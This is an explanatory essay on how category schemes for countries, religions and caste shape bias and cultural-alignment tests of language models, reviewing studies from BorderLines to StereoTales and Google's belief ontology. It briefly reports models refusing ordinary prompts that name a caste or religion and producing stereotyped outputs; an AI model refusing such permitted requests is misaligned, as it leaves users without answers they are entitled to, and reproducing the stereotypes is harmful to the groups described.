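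Models also answer inconsistently about such places. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a dataset of 251 disputed territories, 90 of which have no single known controller. Testers ask about each territory in the claimants' languages and compare the answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) repeated the task with a model that could look up articles from state media. The model's answers differed most between languages when it used only foreign-facing outlets from the country associated with the question's language.

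*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and reported that 15 were inconsistent between the two languages. That count is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen3 Max, a Chinese model, which scored 0 out of 10 in both. The scores also depend on an answer key for a question that governments dispute. Still, a chatbot that treats Taiwan as a country in one language but not in another is an unreliable source for deciding which countries a test should include.

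These studies concern what models write about contested places. Separately, when alignment is scored using a list of countries, a population that is not on the list gets no score.

### Borders and cultures

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*. They examined 20 benchmarks that test what models know about cultures or how they handle cultural values and stereotypes, and criticise several for treating nation-states as cultures. They argue that states are political units, shaped by colonial history and changing economies, and that people and ideas cross their borders. A country's borders may therefore divide a culture or enclose several.

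The benchmarks SeaExam and CulturalAtlas assign norms to countries in statements that begin "In Chinese culture…". BLEnD, CDEval, LLM-GLOBE and X-FACTR group people by nation, which hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. SeaExam also puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere.

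The last two examples do not quite fit the complaint, because both categories are broader than a country. Separate entries for Malaysia and Thailand, or for Egypt and Morocco, would have been an improvement. The argument is stronger for people like Leila, whose parents left Iran, because neither an Iranian nor an American sample is designed to represent the diaspora she belongs to.

AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the national category as "one layer among many", next to local and diasporic ties. They would also compare how people use an idea such as freedom in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. A researcher would learn more from this than from a national average, but it would be much harder to turn into a score. Their study is a close reading of benchmarks, so it does not measure how badly national averages misrepresent people.

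The anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, doubts that researchers can extract values as quantities from answers or behaviour, because values get their meaning from social practice. On that view, replacing the country with another unit would not make an alignment score sound. Schmer-Galunder also concedes that anthropologists spent a long time classifying peoples for colonial administrators, using categories those peoples had not chosen.

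Other social scientists defend the nation as a unit. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises the dispute. Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units that people organise themselves around, and that they affect values more than demographic differences within a country or a religion shared across the world do. Fischer and Schwartz had argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them.

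Both claims can be true. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variation in some value, religion for 5% and age for 3%. Then 90% of the variation is between people in the same country, but country is still the best single predictor of the three.

### What country explains in Europe

Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, to measure how much country matters for alignment. They chose it over the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen that survey and its published results in training. They also wanted measures that are comparable across countries. They cite work suggesting that some of the World Values Survey's measures of values are not comparable outside rich democracies, and other work that found the European survey's value questions more reliable across countries.

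They selected 47 questions on values and opinions and put each one 20 times, in English, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They took each model's most common answer and left out eight questions that some models would not answer. They then compared each model with every individual respondent instead of with a national average. For person $p$ and model $m$, the score is

$$A_{p,m}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{|a_{p,q}-a_{m,q}|}{R_q}\right),$$

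where $a$ is the number of the chosen answer, $R_q$ is the number of options and $Q$ is the set of questions. If a model answers 1 on a five-point scale and a person answers 4, the score for that question is $1-3/5=0.4$. (Because the formula divides by five and not four, even people at the opposite end of the scale from the model score 0.2.)

The researchers used each person's score to see which characteristics went with high and low scores. They examined country and 15 social variables, including education, income, occupation, religion and time spent online. These are some of the gaps, averaged over the ten models.

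| Groups compared | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Sweden had the highest average score and Bulgaria the lowest, and the gap between them was wider than the gap for any social variable. People with more education or higher incomes generally scored higher. Among religious groups, Muslims scored furthest below the overall average, by 0.035, and scores generally fell as religiosity rose. A single "Christian" category would have hidden the gap between Protestants and Eastern Orthodox Christians, which was one of the widest in the study.

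Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights may explain much of the religious gap, because most of the models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. Country probably explains some of the gap too. Eastern Orthodox Christians are concentrated in a few countries, and these averages do not separate the effect of their religion from the effect of living in Bulgaria, for example.

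The comparison by gender covers only women and men. The survey offered "other" as an answer, but so few of the 50,000 respondents chose it that the researchers left the group out.

Countries might differ only because the social make-up of their populations does. If Sweden has more graduates than Bulgaria, and graduates score higher, education could explain part of the gap. To check this, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same make-up. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, for instance, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

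They then calculated how much of the variation in individual scores could be predicted from country and from 15 social variables. Country alone explained 7.3% for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. For every model, this was at least roughly as much as all the social variables explained together. Country and the social variables combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. Allowing the variables to interact added little, which suggests that the social gaps are much the same across Europe.

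The result changed when values were defined more narrowly. For 21 of the 47 questions, the survey describes an imaginary person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. On these questions, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium, and less relative to the social variables. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, country still explained much more than the social variables did. Some of the other questions, such as whether enough governments will act on climate change, are about forecasts more than values. Answers to them may depend on a country's politics and news.

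Wightman and colleagues think their results support both sides of the older dispute. This seems too generous, because they measured variation in people's closeness to a model, not variation in their values. Among the same respondents, nations explained 7.3% of the variation in closeness to one model and 27.8% for another, so neither figure can be the share of variation in European values that nations explain.

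A model can also score well without sharing people's values, by choosing answers near the middle of the scale. Nobody's answer can be more than half the scale away from the middle. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest overall scores, both tended to choose the middle.

Country still seems worth keeping for a first look at whose answers a model resembles, because it captured differences that 15 other variables did not. But people in the same country differ so much that country is weak grounds for telling a Bulgarian user that a model does not share her values.

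### Testing for a shared set of answers

Even a divided population has an average. *Cultural consensus theory*, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, offers a test of whether people share one set of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor applied it to World Values Survey data from ten countries in 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption.

The researcher first calculates how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate across the questions in a domain. If people have all learned the same culture, some better than others, a single pattern should explain most of these correlations. The share it explains is

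$$VE=\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r\lambda_r},$$

where the $\lambda$s are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each one measures the strength of one independent pattern, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. Every respondent then gets a "competence" score for how closely they follow the main pattern. The consensus answer to a question is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence.

Pothugunta and Lalor did this for the human respondents and, separately, for ten language models told to answer as someone from each country. They worded the instruction six ways, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country. They checked how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one, and subtracted the human $VE$ from the models' $VE$. A positive difference means the models agreed with each other more than people did. The first figure in each table cell is for five ethnically diverse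 countries, and the second is for five more uniform ones.

| Domain | Share of consensus answers that matched | Models' $VE$ minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00; 0.80 | +0.17; +0.18 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 0.80; 0.88 | +0.23; +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 0.36; 0.48 | +0.20; +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44; 0.36 | −0.03; −0.31 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the consensus answer but exaggerated how widely people share it. On science and technology, they agreed on answers that usually differed from the human consensus. Across all 12 domains and both groups of countries, the models agreed more than people did in 18 of 24 averages. However, the 60 sets of answers came from only ten models, which may have inflated their agreement.

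Happiness and well-being showed the opposite result, but the questions in that category ask how often people have gone without food, medicine or a safe home. Agreement in their answers may reflect shared prosperity more than shared culture. Liu and colleagues removed questions about people's experiences from their own test.

Pothugunta and Lalor chose the two groups of countries using an index of the chance that two random people in a country belong to different ethnic groups. The index ranges from 0.011 for Japan to 0.657 for Peru. It is mathematically the same as the index that Wang and colleagues used to decide which first names were "White". It requires a list of ethnic groups for every country, so this test of national categories depends on ethnic categories.

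Ethnic diversity made no clear difference in most comparisons. The models' excess agreement differed significantly between the two groups of countries only for happiness and well-being, and the share of matching answers did not differ significantly in any domain. With five countries in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences, but its results are no reason to assume that an ethnically uniform country is a safer unit for an alignment test.

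As Pothugunta and Lalor write it, the method can also miss a split between two opposed groups. Suppose half of a country answers four questions 1, 4, 1, 4 and the other half answers 4, 1, 4, 1. One pattern explains all the correlations, because the halves are exact opposites, so $VE$ is 1. The competence formula takes absolute values, so everyone gets the same high score. The consensus answer to every question is then 2.5, which nobody gave. In the theory, negative competence scores are normally a warning of such a split, so a researcher who wants to know whether a country is a sound unit would need to check for them before taking the absolute value.

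## Can a scheme of religions and beliefs be built that its members accept?

Religion crosses national borders, and in Europe how well a model matches people's opinions varies with their religion. But testing a model by religion requires a list of religions, and religions are even harder to list than countries. In 2024 three researchers at Google published an unusually detailed account of their attempt to build such a list. They drafted a scheme, showed it to believers and revised it when people objected, going through about seven versions.

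### Why religions are hard to list

Sorting religions by their gods, perhaps the most obvious method, fails. Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021) reports that a third of India's Buddhists said they do not believe in God. Most Hindus (61%) said there is "only one God with many manifestations", which is neither quite monotheism nor quite polytheism.

Belief may not be what makes someone a member of a religious group. Miriam, the imaginary atheist of Jewish descent, could belong by ancestry. Angelus News, citing Pew's research, reports that 26% of Indian Hindus consider being Hindu only a matter of religion, 34% only a matter of ancestry or culture, and 36% both.

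People can also follow several traditions at once. In China, the traditional religions overlap and put little weight on exclusive membership, so the number of believers depends on the question asked. Pew first used a mixture of questions about identity, belief and practice, and estimated that 52% of Chinese people had no religion in 2010. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) relies on a single question, "What is your religion?", which surveys usually ask with a Chinese word that implies organised religion. It puts the figure for the same year at 87%. Mainly because of this change, the estimated share of the world's population with no religion in 2010 rose from 16% to 23%, a difference of roughly half a billion people.

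Many developers avoid such problems by copying a list of the largest religions. Google researchers Fischella, van Liemt and Zhang advise against this in *Ontology of Belief Diversity* (2024). They point out that Wikipedia's list, ranked by number of followers, left out Judaism despite its influence on other faiths. They also think that ranking religions suggests that some are superior to others.

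Some scholars think the category of religion is itself the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, European writers widened the concept in stages. In the seventeenth century Edward Herbert held that every religion recognises a supreme deity. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor required only "belief in spiritual beings", which included the worship of many gods and the cult of the dead. Later definitions also accepted belief in an impersonal order, such as the Dao, and only these later definitions include forms of Buddhism without gods. Other scholars define religion by what it does for people, such as uniting them into a moral community, and by that standard nationalism may qualify.

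Masuzawa's *The Invention of World Religions* examines how the idea of "world religions" arose in modern European thought. The historian of religions Jonathan Z. Smith went further in 1982, writing that "there is no data for religion" and that scholars had created the category for their own purposes (reproduced in the University of Alabama's *Grist for the Millstone*, 2017). That account is incomplete, since governments have imprisoned Jehovah's Witnesses without consulting scholars about what counts as a religion. But the history gives a designer reason to distrust any definition that fits Christianity best.

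### Seven versions of one scheme

Fischella and colleagues wanted a scheme that would give everyone "a sense of belonging" and still be short enough to use. They collected comments from an internal committee and from groups of believers.

| Version | Headings or changes | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| First | Secular beliefs and organised religions, with several layers below them, partly by number of gods | Too complicated; Buddhism and Hinduism both range from many gods to none |
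| 2.0 | Rationalism, empiricism, dharma, religion | The labels were controversial, and it was unclear why there were four |
| 2.1 | Human reason, perception, testimony | Most groups found "perception" insubstantial |
| 2.2 | New wording; Hindu terms moved | Hindus thought it an improvement, but some Buddhists found it confusing |
| 2.3 | "Dharma" added to a heading called "discernment"; Buddhism given its own section | Other groups wanted "dharma" removed to simplify the chart |
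| 2.4 | "Dharma" removed; Hindu section simplified | None reported |
| Final | Perception, introspection, testimony | None reported |

Fischella and colleagues made their biggest change after the first version, when they decided to group beliefs by how people justify them. This is a question in *epistemology*, the study of knowledge. Philosophers commonly recognise five sources of knowledge: perception, introspection, reason, memory and testimony. The researchers dropped reason and memory because every belief system uses them to draw conclusions from its starting points. They placed atheism and agnosticism under perception, and Buddhism, Hinduism and indigenous beliefs under introspection. They placed religions such as Christianity and Islam under testimony, which means relying on what others have passed on.

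They derived three principles from the process. A scheme should have a simple hierarchy, with one layer of headings above the individual beliefs, so that people whose faith is not listed still fit under a heading. It should not group beliefs by traits that merely accompany them, such as geography or race, which rules out a heading like "Eastern religions". And it should group beliefs by how their followers justify them.

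The scheme breaks the second principle with "Indigenous", one of its eight beliefs, which combines folk religions with modern paganism. The peoples in this group have in common mostly that their traditions come from a particular place or ancestry, and they do not obviously share a way of justifying beliefs. For many of these peoples, and for the third of Indian Hindus who define being Hindu by ancestry or culture, descent is arguably part of the religion rather than a trait that happens to accompany it.

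The third principle also leads to debatable decisions. Fischella and colleagues put Hinduism under the heading of introspection because its texts often allow personal interpretation and leave the final judgement to the individual. Many Protestants would say much the same about the Bible. The researchers accept that every belief system uses several kinds of justification and that the headings are only a loose guide. A diagram of overlapping circles would have shown this better, but they judged it too complicated.

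The scheme has a deeper problem because it treats a religion as a set of propositions that need support. Herbert did something similar when he modelled religion on Protestant belief and left out ritual and group membership. Fischella and colleagues hope to add rites, places of worship and history later.

To choose the individual beliefs, they started from Pew's 2012 list and set three requirements. A belief had to be fundamental (not derived from other beliefs), have a large and lasting historical impact, and be distinct from those already on the list. The eight they tested are agnosticism, atheism, Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, indigenous beliefs, Islam and Judaism. This list restores Judaism but omits Sikhism, although the world has more Sikhs than Jews. Harpreet, whose religion was also missing from the list that Neumann and colleagues used, would have to pick a heading. Sikhs revere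 a scripture, which suggests testimony, but also practise meditation, which suggests introspection.

The scheme has no good place for people without a religion who are neither atheists nor agnostics. Fischella and colleagues split the Pew Research Center's "unaffiliated" group into atheism and agnosticism. But Pew counts people as unaffiliated if they name no religion, "even if they hold religious beliefs and attend worship services". A Chinese woman who makes offerings to several deities but answers "none" to the survey question about religion is in this group.

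It is unclear whether the members accepted the scheme. Fischella and colleagues write that they continued until they reached "mutual agreement", but the only unanimous decision they describe is the removal of "dharma". They took the final headings from the philosophical literature, and kept "perception" even though most groups had found the word insubstantial. They do not explain who had to agree to the final version, or how they established that everyone did.

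### Sorting 120 terms

To test the scheme, the researchers asked people to sort 120 English terms related to religion, taken from sources such as the database Wikidata. The participants were ten volunteers who led faith communities in an employee group and ten paid annotators who were expert linguists. They could place a term under one of the three headings or under a particular belief. The share of annotators who chose a given category tended to be higher for the headings than for particular beliefs, and Fischella and colleagues conclude that the headings help people agree.

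That result was almost inevitable, because two people who both connect a term with Christianity also agree that it belongs to testimony, but people who agree on testimony may still disagree about whether the term is Christian or Muslim.

People also agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. Researchers commonly correct for this with a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

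where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Suppose that two annotators agree on 60% of terms when they choose among three headings and on 50% when they choose among eight beliefs. If each option is equally popular, chance alone gives 33% agreement in the first case and 12.5% in the second. Kappa is then 0.40 for the headings and 0.43 for the beliefs, so the annotators did slightly better on the task that looked harder. These figures are invented, but Fischella and colleagues report no correction of this kind, so we cannot tell whether the headings helped.

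They do mention two other problems. The annotators disagreed most about introspection, the heading for the Hindu and Buddhist terms that had caused so much trouble during the design. The annotators agreed most about testimony, but followers of testimony religions were overrepresented among the participants, and people may know the vocabulary of their own religion best.

### Can a heading stand in for its members?

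The second experiment tested whether developers could check a model on a few categories instead of the long list of religions. The researchers used PaLM, an earlier Google language model, and inserted 18 terms into five prompts. The terms were the three headings, the eight beliefs and seven others, such as "Catholic" and "Sufi". The researchers scored the model's answers with a dictionary that rates each word from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and averaged the scores.

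The scores for perception and its two members were as follows.

| Prompt | "Perception" | Agnostic | Atheist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: "… practitioners are" | 0.07 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1: most fundamental aspect of your belief | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 2: most unique aspect of your belief | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3: what others should know about your belief | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| 4: what makes you a strong believer | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

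Fischella and colleagues point out that all three terms scored low on prompts 1 and 3. But on prompt 4 the heading, "perception", had a positive score, while both its members, agnosticism and atheism, had negative ones. The mismatch was worse on prompt 0, where "perception" tied for the highest score of all 18 terms and its members had the two lowest. A developer who tested only the headings would have missed the two groups the model wrote about least favourably.

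The most likely reason is that "perception" is not a name for atheists. A model asked what makes someone a strong believer in perception will probably write about the senses. The scores are also crude, because a fair description of agnosticism may well contain words such as "doubt", which can lower the average even when the text isn't hostile. The researchers give no margins of error, so small differences between the terms mean little.

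The eight beliefs are not reliable substitutes for their branches either. On prompt 4, "Christian" scored 0.02, "Catholic" 0.13 and "Anabaptist" 0.15. On prompt 3, "Muslim" scored 0.09 and "Rohingya" −0.06.

The Rohingya are an ethnic group from Myanmar, most of whom are Muslims and some of whom are Hindus, but Fischella and colleagues describe them as a sect of Islam. The mistake is small, but it confuses religion with ethnicity, which violates the scheme's second principle. Text about the Rohingya is often about persecution, which may explain the negative score.

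So the headings do not work as a shortcut for testing, but the objection to counting gods is sound, and people whose faith is not listed can at least place themselves under a heading. The record of complaints is probably the most useful part of the work. The next designer can learn from it that "religion" is a bad heading for only some religions, and that a change that pleases Hindus may confuse Buddhists.

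### Fourteen faiths, or any faith at all

Research on religious bias in language models is still scant, according to *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), but two studies from May 2026 took opposite approaches to the list of groups. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) lengthened the list to 14. They told 20 models that the user had belonged to one group for life and now felt drawn to another. They asked about every ordered pair of groups, which made 182 questions per model. Another model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

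Let $J_r$ be a model's average rating when someone wants to join religion $r$, and $L_r$ its average when someone wants to leave. If $J_r$ is higher than $L_r$, the model favours that religion. The asymmetry of a model over all $R$ religions is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}|J_r-L_r|.$$

Every model had some asymmetry. On average, they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Atheists and agnostics fared alike, as a shared heading would suggest. But Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses would both belong under the testimony heading, so an average for that heading would hide the difference between them. The study's own "minority religions" heading has the same defect, because it covers both Bahá'ís and Jehovah's Witnesses.

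The list of 14 also leaves out Eastern Orthodox Christians and historically Black Protestant churches. Israelsen and colleagues omitted them so that Christian groups would not dominate the comparisons. That aim is reasonable, but Wightman and colleagues found that one of their widest gaps in Europe was between Protestants and Orthodox Christians. The list does include Latter-day Saints, whom broader lists usually merge with other Christians. This may be because people tend to remember the groups they know, and most of the researchers who made the list work at Brigham Young University, which the Latter-day Saints' church runs.

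Israelsen and colleagues do not call the asymmetries bias, because religions differ in ways that may justify different advice. Some do not accept converts, for example, so a model that discourages someone from converting to one of them may be giving accurate advice.

They also assume in their question that people have one religion at a time. One of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often suggested combining the old faith with the new. Six human raters rated this as strong encouragement, since the user would gain new beliefs. The rating model tended to rate it as discouragement, since the user would keep the old ones. The two interpretations fit different ideas of what a religion is, and the human raters' interpretation would probably seem more natural in much of China.

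Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, avoided using a list of religions. They put 150 everyday questions, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity, to 27 models and checked whether each answer mentioned religion at all. An answer that mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader received the full score. In every category of question, the models mentioned religion less often than 1,125 Americans expected. They mentioned it more often for abstract questions about death or meaning than for questions about grief, marriage or addiction.

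The researchers chose the 150 questions from a pool of 343 because the models and the public differed most on them, which partly explains the size of the gap. The contrast between abstract and practical questions is more informative. A test without a list of religions also cannot detect favouritism between them, so a model that recommended a priest to every user, including Harpreet, would get a perfect score.

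Wingate and colleagues still had to decide what counts as religious. They criticise models for suggesting meditation but not prayer, yet their scoring rules accept meditation as a religious practice, so the kind of answer they criticise could pass.

### Caste, the missing axis

Caste is a hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia that people maintain largely by marrying within their own group. The classical scheme has four ranks: Brahmins, Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", are outside and below it, as are the Adivasi, or tribal peoples. The ranks contain over 3,000 smaller castes. Caste began in Hinduism, but many Indians of other religions also have a caste. A list of religions therefore cannot cover caste, and caste is not among the nine axes that Majumdar and colleagues took from American and European law.

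The omission matters because models have learned much about caste. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete the sentence "The sewage cleaner is", and it often answered "Dalit". When they asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin".

Tests that name the groups openly can miss such associations. *IndiCASA* (2025) mentions that Google's Gemma models often refused to answer when a prompt named a caste or religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the names with hints, such as wearing a sacred thread for a Brahmin or praying *namaz* for a Muslim. The model reads a short story about two people and has to say which of them did something. Often the story does not give enough information to tell. The right answer is then "unknown", and a model that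 picks a person may be relying on a stereotype.

One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, declined to judge "a Muslim" or "Mohammed" but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day. Vedula and colleagues tested 11 models on six axes and found the most severe bias on caste and the least on gender. Showing the models a few worked examples first reduced the bias from hints by 79% overall, but left caste bias four times as high as bias on any other axis. *IndiCASA*, which used other models and a different measure, found about as much bias over caste as over wealth and class. So caste may not always be the worst axis, but neither study gives a reason to leave it out.

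Vedula and colleagues kept a hint only if annotators agreed on its meaning with a kappa of at least 0.60. This check was stricter than the one Fischella and colleagues used. No hint for race passed it, so Vedula and colleagues dropped race. The annotators answered in their own words, and the team recorded answers outside its list of groups, such as "Middle East", as "neutral". Leila's group, which had no box on the British census form, is missing here too.

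Adding caste to a list of axes is only a start, because castes are ranked. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) changed the caste and income in real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site, then asked models to rate each profile from the point of view of a bride or groom of a stated caste. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalits were penalized further. A tester using an unranked list of five castes could find that the groups' ratings differ, but not that they follow the traditional ranking.

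A low rating can be accurate, since the models had to judge "social acceptance", among other things, and many Indian families do reject a marriage between a Brahmin and a Dalit. But a matchmaking service that ranked candidates by these ratings would help enforce the prejudice they reflect. The five-caste scheme also leaves out the Adivasi and the thousands of smaller castes within which most people marry.

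Indian law has another scheme, with four categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and a "General" category for everyone else. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, used it to compare a model's output with official statistics. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When they asked only for a story about a birth and the caste of the people in it, the General castes' share was 34 to 54 percentage points above their share of the state's population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story sometimes reduced the gap and sometimes overcorrected.

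Naik and colleagues were surprised that the stories contained far more marriages between castes than Indian society does. They cite a 2012 survey in which about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines. GPT-4 Turbo probably picked the bride's and the groom's castes independently, which would make 67% of couples mixed with three categories of equal size. It had apparently learned the names of the castes but not the rule of marrying within one's caste, which keeps them separate.

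The legal categories are coarse. Seth and colleagues counted a marriage as inter-caste only if the spouses came from different legal categories, but many Indians would also call a marriage between two different General castes inter-caste. Religions other than Hinduism and Islam appeared so rarely that the team had to merge them into "other" for the statistics. For the state of Odisha, the model wrote more about minorities when the researchers asked for variety, but it usually called them just "tribal" without naming a tribe. A tester who counted only the categories would have recorded this as an improvement.

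Even a good national scheme may fit badly in one state. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) presents a test for Goa, a former Portuguese colony on India's west coast, with 37 groups on eight axes. Barbosa, who is Goan, chose the groups and checked them informally with other Goans. The groups include Bamons and Chardos, castes of Goan Catholics that would have no place in a scheme that put caste under Hinduism. They also include "Gulfies", people who have returned from working in the Gulf, whom national tests leave out.

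Some of these groups are also occupations, which complicates counterfactual tests. The Render are toddy tappers, who collect sap from palm trees. If a tester changes "Render" to "fishermen" in a sentence about tapping palms and a model scores the original higher, the score reflects a fact about the Render's work, not prejudice. Barbosa and colleagues rewrote such sentences in general terms or deleted them.

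The test was run on five older-style language models in English and in Konkani, Goa's own language. In English, most of the models preferred stereotyped sentences. In Konkani, they showed almost no preference, but only because they barely understood the language.

Three native Goan annotators from different regions and religious communities had first judged whether Goans would recognise each of 370 stereotypes that GPT-4o mini had generated. Their agreement was moderate by convention (kappa = 0.446), and Barbosa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences between Goa's communities. They kept the 316 stereotypes that at least two annotators recognised, so they could easily have excluded a stereotype that only one community knows.

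## What do badly chosen categories do to a model's behaviour?

Categories affect what models do as well as what testers find, because developers use them to clean training data, to decide what a model may write or draw, and to describe its users. Developers also tend to repair only the faults that their tests reveal, so a fault that testers miss because of badly chosen categories will probably stay in the model.

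### Groups that nobody checks

If a developer's tests leave out a group, a model can treat members of that group badly for years without anyone noticing, as could easily have happened to the Brazilian patients in Boston. The omission allows the bad treatment to continue, though it isn't the cause.

Such cases are hard to document because, by definition, nobody has measured them. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) came closer than most to documenting them by using an unusually long list of groups. They had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character (that she rented her home, for example) and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then read every story and recorded whatever else it revealed about the character.

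The team chose the scheme's 19 axes and 79 groups for their relevance to fairness. Besides age, gender and religion, the axes include housing, literacy, marital status and whether someone lives in a town or the country. The scheme uses 11 regions of origin instead of race. It has no axis for caste, and the only named groups under religion are Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, and atheist or agnostic. A story about Harpreet would go under "other", so even this scheme cannot show how models write about Sikhs.

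To find stereotypes, the team compared how often characters with attribute $a$ also had attribute $b$ with how often $b$ appeared overall:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}.$$

The study kept pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations. 247 people in Britain rated how much the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Leading models now answer almost every question correctly on BBQ, a popular multiple-choice test of bias, but each of the 23 models in this study produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Twelve of the models gave Jewish characters jobs in finance disproportionately often.

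The models also rated how harmful the associations were. They rated stereotypes about age, religion, education, income and immigration status, among others, as less harmful than the human raters did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research. We would expect this pattern if developers fix what they test, but it is weak evidence that they do. The differences were at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and 90% of the human raters were White. Religion also doesn't fit the explanation, because it is a standard axis in bias tests for language models.

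One of Le Jeune and colleagues' results depended on which groups they listed as protected. For each language, they listed the minorities they considered protected and predicted that models would produce more harmful associations about them in that language than in others. Spanish seemed to be an exception, with fewer harmful associations about Muslims. The researchers attribute this to not having listed Muslims as protected for Portuguese. The comparison therefore included Portuguese stories, which contained more harmful associations about Muslims and made the Spanish stories look less harmful.

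### When a group's name counts as a danger sign

Sometimes a scheme includes a group only as a sign that content may be offensive. The best-known case is C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a blocklist. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list came from a search engine, which used it to keep offensive words out of its search suggestions. It included "sex" as well as slurs for gay and Black people. A page of health advice for gay men, or an essay about being called one of those slurs, could easily contain a blocked word and be discarded. The 2021 study found that the filter was more likely to remove pages that mention minorities, according to a summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024).

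A classifier that learns from examples can make a similar mistake without a blocklist. Suppose that 10% of the comments on a website are abusive, and that the word "gay" appears in 3% of the abusive comments and 0.4% of the others. The chance that a comment containing the word is abusive is then

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.03}{0.10\times 0.03+0.90\times 0.004}\approx 0.45.$$

That is more than four times the average, so the classifier learns to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. These figures are invented, but Dixon and colleagues described the real problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). Harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Adding more harmless text with such words to the training data reduced the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, still cites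 the study.

Both cases are in the past, but blocklists are still used. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined four filters for training data, one of which removes any text containing a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, whatever the context. The study also compared three *guardrails*, which are models that check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Meta's Llama Guard agreed only moderately with the other two (kappa of 0.34 and 0.30). Its 14 categories of harm come from Meta's usage policy and give a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property. A developer who switches to another company's guardrail therefore also adopts that company's view of what is dangerous.

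Newer classifiers seem to react less to a group's name alone. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as detectors of hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences only for some groups. Among sentences with the same wording, the differences between groups in false alarms shrank towards zero, but the differences in how much real hate the models missed did not.

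This is progress, but the classifier still removes a person's post for using a reclaimed slur. Whether that makes it biased against Black people depends on whether their ways of speaking are part of the comparison or held constant. A similar choice arises in a résumé study over the associations of the name "Jamal". Context is also still hard to judge in cases that have little to do with the group. The model MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, even though it often identified the quotation in its explanations.

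### Race and gender where they do not belong

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Gemini produced images of female popes and racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often played down or left out white people. Google paused the feature within weeks.

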